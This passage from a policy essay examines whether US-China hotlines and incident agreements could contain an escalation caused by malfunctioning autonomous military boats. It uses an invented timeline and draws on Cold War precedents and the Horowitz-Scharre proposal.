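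Outsiders cannot inspect the software, so the claim that "the software did it" would be harder to believe than the story about the map. The claim is also a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack, as it would be on the civilian channel, so officials may discount it even when it is honest. They may even doubt the caller's identity. In 2022, the Institute for Security and Technology published a database of hoax calls between leaders.

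But an explanation can help prevent a conflict even if the other side only pretends to believe it. During the Syrian war, American and Russian officers were in constant contact over a line between their headquarters. In February 2018, fighters who included Russian mercenaries advanced on an American position near Deir ez-Zor. The Americans called the Russian command, which said the men were not Russia's. American aircraft and artillery then killed dozens of them at least. The denial probably helped keep the two governments from fighting, since Moscow could hardly retaliate for the deaths of men it had just disowned. A Chinese leader who wanted a way out of a crisis might similarly accept a story about faulty software without believing it.

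A hotline caller who cannot count on being trusted needs to say things the other side can check. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate, and the Soviet navy was close enough to see where they went. Two days later, Johnson passed on news that Israel was stopping its attacks in Syria. Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that this was "not borne out" by events. Kosygin could check both messages, but checking made only the accurate one more credible.

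For an AI accident, the equivalent would be to pull the remaining boats back some distance in plain view. This is more convincing than an apology because the side that does it gives something up.

### Whether there is time

Suppose American and Chinese uncrewed boats are monitoring each other east of Taiwan. This timeline is invented except for the 12-hour wait for a call, which is how long the American ambassador waited to see a Chinese diplomat in 2001.

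| Beijing time | At sea and in headquarters | On the line |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | An American boat takes a low-flying Chinese drone for an attack and shoots it down | Nothing |
| 02:01 | Two Chinese boats automatically return fire | Nothing |
| 02:04 | More American boats join in and hit a Chinese frigate, killing 12 sailors | Nothing |
| 02:06 | The shooting stops | Nothing |
| 02:25 | First reports reach both regional headquarters | Nothing |
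| 03:30 | A Chinese commander asks Beijing for permission to strike back | The Pentagon requests a call in writing |
| 06:00 | Party leaders meet | No reply |
| 09:00 | Chinese missiles hit an American destroyer with 300 people on board | No reply |
| 14:00 | American commanders are choosing their own targets | The call takes place |

Beijing would not have broken the rules for the defence telephone link, which give the other side longer than that to respond.

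A message can prevent the next move only if

learning + clearance + connection + delivery < time until that move.

"Learning" is the time the caller takes to find out what happened, "clearance" is the time it takes to get permission to say so, and "delivery" is the time the news takes to reach whoever can stop the move. In the timeline, learning took 25 minutes, clearance took 65 minutes and connection took ten and a half hours. With half an hour for delivery, the total is twelve and a half hours, but the missiles were launched after seven hours.

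If two duty officers had an open text line and standing permission to send basic facts, clearance might take 10 minutes and connection one minute. The total would be 66 minutes, and the party leaders would have the American message almost three hours before they met. That is a large gain for cheap equipment. But no line could have stopped the Chinese boats from returning fire, because they did so within a minute. Only changing the boats' instructions beforehand could have prevented it.

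### Whether the line is for AI at all

The American and Chinese military agreements of 1998 to 2015 contain nothing specific to AI, and neither government mentioned AI after their officers' crisis talks in November 2026. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh argue that the existing communication lines lack people who can describe an AI failure and judge its severity, and that the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures.

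They define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They would exclude clearly adversarial incidents that one side attributes to the other state. It is unclear whether the boats off Taiwan would be excluded, because Washington would call the shooting a malfunction and Beijing might well call it an attack.

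Elmgren and Koh prefer a channel between civilian agencies, because political disputes tend to interrupt military channels first. That is a good reason, but a civilian regulator cannot order a navy not to fire. Godek and Elmgren want the two governments to adapt the maritime talks, the defence policy talks and the telephone link to cover military AI in the physical world. The two proposals fit together fairly well if the civilian office deals with escaped software and the military channels deal with boats and aircraft.

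Officers can discuss subjects that no agreement lists, as Milley did in 2020 when he called about a rumour. Of the six conditions, a list agreed in advance is the least necessary in a crisis. It mainly saves time, but it also lets an officer report a fault without seeming to confess to something worse. The easiest first step would be to add an annex on uncrewed vessels to the 2014 rules of behaviour, since the two sides added one on aircraft within a year.

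### What the Cold War agreements did

The Moscow-Washington hotline did best at ensuring that someone would answer. Operators on both sides tested it every hour, so somebody was always there, and written messages gave leaders time to read before they replied. The two governments exchanged 20 messages during the 1967 war. But Miller is clear that leaders could use the line for anything. They did not use it in the tense weeks before that war, and in 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger sent a message over it to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

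Two later agreements set rules for how forces behaved before anyone needed to call. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other so closely that some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to follow the ordinary rules against collisions and use agreed signals, and barred them from aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks. Naval officers met every year to review the incidents, with little publicity. Harassment declined, though it did not end.

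The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, which the two countries' top officers signed in June 1989, went further. It covered four things:

- entering the other side's territory by mistake or in an emergency
- using lasers in ways that could injure people or damage equipment
- disrupting the other side's operations in areas where both had agreed to take special care
- interfering with command networks in ways that could cause harm

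It also gave field commanders agreed radio frequencies and set phrases, so that a pilot who had strayed across a border could explain himself without waiting for Moscow or Washington. The clause on command networks would suit an AI agent that strays into a warning system, but the United States and China have no public equivalent. There is little evidence of how well the agreement worked, because relations were already improving when it took effect in 1990 and the Soviet Union broke up the next year.

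The 2014 rules between the United States and China borrow a good deal from the 1972 American-Soviet agreement, yet dangerous encounters continued. One likely reason is that China would have to do most of the holding back from close approaches off its coast. The American and Soviet navies shadowed each other all over the world, so each wanted the same restraint from the other.

### Rules for autonomous systems

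In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled partly on the 1972 agreement and partly on prize law, the old rules on how warships and privateers could stop and seize ships in wartime. A captain months from home had to act on his own, as a drone does when it loses its radio link, and the rules let other sailors predict roughly what he would do.

Their main idea is to regulate behaviour rather than software. Nobody can see a drone's code from outside, but anyone nearby can see whether it keeps its distance or fires first. The agreement could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas, and a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre discuss three further measures:

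- Declared rules of fire. A state announces that its autonomous vessels will fire only if someone fires on them. If every state does the same, nobody's machines should start a fight.
- Markings. Paint, lights or radio signals show how autonomous a vessel is.
- Closed areas. States keep autonomous systems out of places where an encounter would be especially risky.

Under a rule against firing first, the American boat in the timeline would have let the drone pass, and 12 sailors would have lived. The rule is the most promising answer to the problem of time because it works in the first minute. But a boat with poor sensors could mistakenly detect an attack and fire back, so two fleets that both followed the rule could still end up shooting at each other. A rival would also have more reason to come very close and jam or photograph a boat that may not respond.

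States may drop such rules in wartime. Prize law required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed it to gunfire, and the rule collapsed in the First World War. So an autonomous incidents agreement would be for peacetime and crises. A state can also put false markings on a boat, and even honest markings may confuse people when a system switches between modes.

In a February 2020 article, Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the PLA, cited the 1972 agreement and argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI. One officer's article is weak evidence of Chinese policy. Beijing could object, as it does to other safety rules, that a code of conduct for American drones near China would normalize their presence. It might be more interested in closed areas because they would limit where the drones go, but Washington would dislike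 them for the same reason, and neither side could easily agree to a boundary around Taiwan. A deal would probably need to include some rules of conduct and some closed areas.

Horowitz restated the proposal in 2026 and suggested building it on the existing maritime talks. The idea has received little detailed study. The charity adviser Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. After one workshop, a participant guessed that the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building for autonomous systems than anyone ever had before (Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*).

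### The case for an imperfect line

Defenders of military channels can say that this sets the bar too high, because most crises last for days. The crisis over the American aircrew held on Hainan lasted 11 days, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 lasted nearly four. Even in the invented timeline, the shooting stops after six minutes, and Chinese leaders then choose to fire missiles at nine o'clock, though nothing forces them to. If they waited a day, the Pentagon's call would arrive in time, and American engineers would have had a night to study the boat's records. So real crises mostly last long enough to meet the condition about time, except during the first exchange of fire, and the extra time helps the caller learn more.

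In addition, leaders rather than software decide whether to go to war. Horowitz thinks the risks of AI may make governments more cautious about where they use it, and armed forces are often slow to trust new equipment. Leaders' control over war partly answers the worry about authority, because Trump and Xi can talk to each other directly and give orders to their forces. It helps less with smaller incidents that nobody wants to take to a president.

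A hotline can be worth having without meeting all six conditions. A message that Beijing only half believes may still persuade a commander to wait for more evidence. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that partly successful agreements can improve stability, and Miller calls the hotline an insurance policy worth having. Meeting all six conditions is necessary to stop an escalation reliably, but not to slow one down.

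None of this resolves the doubts about whether Beijing will answer the phone after Chinese deaths, or whether it will believe an American who blames a machine. More time could even make Beijing less likely to believe that explanation if each side spends it collecting evidence against the other.

The reply about time is also weaker where nuclear weapons are involved. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI the more certain they are that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. China has less reason to be certain of this than the United States, and its forces are working towards launching on warning, which would leave officers only minutes to recognise a false alarm.
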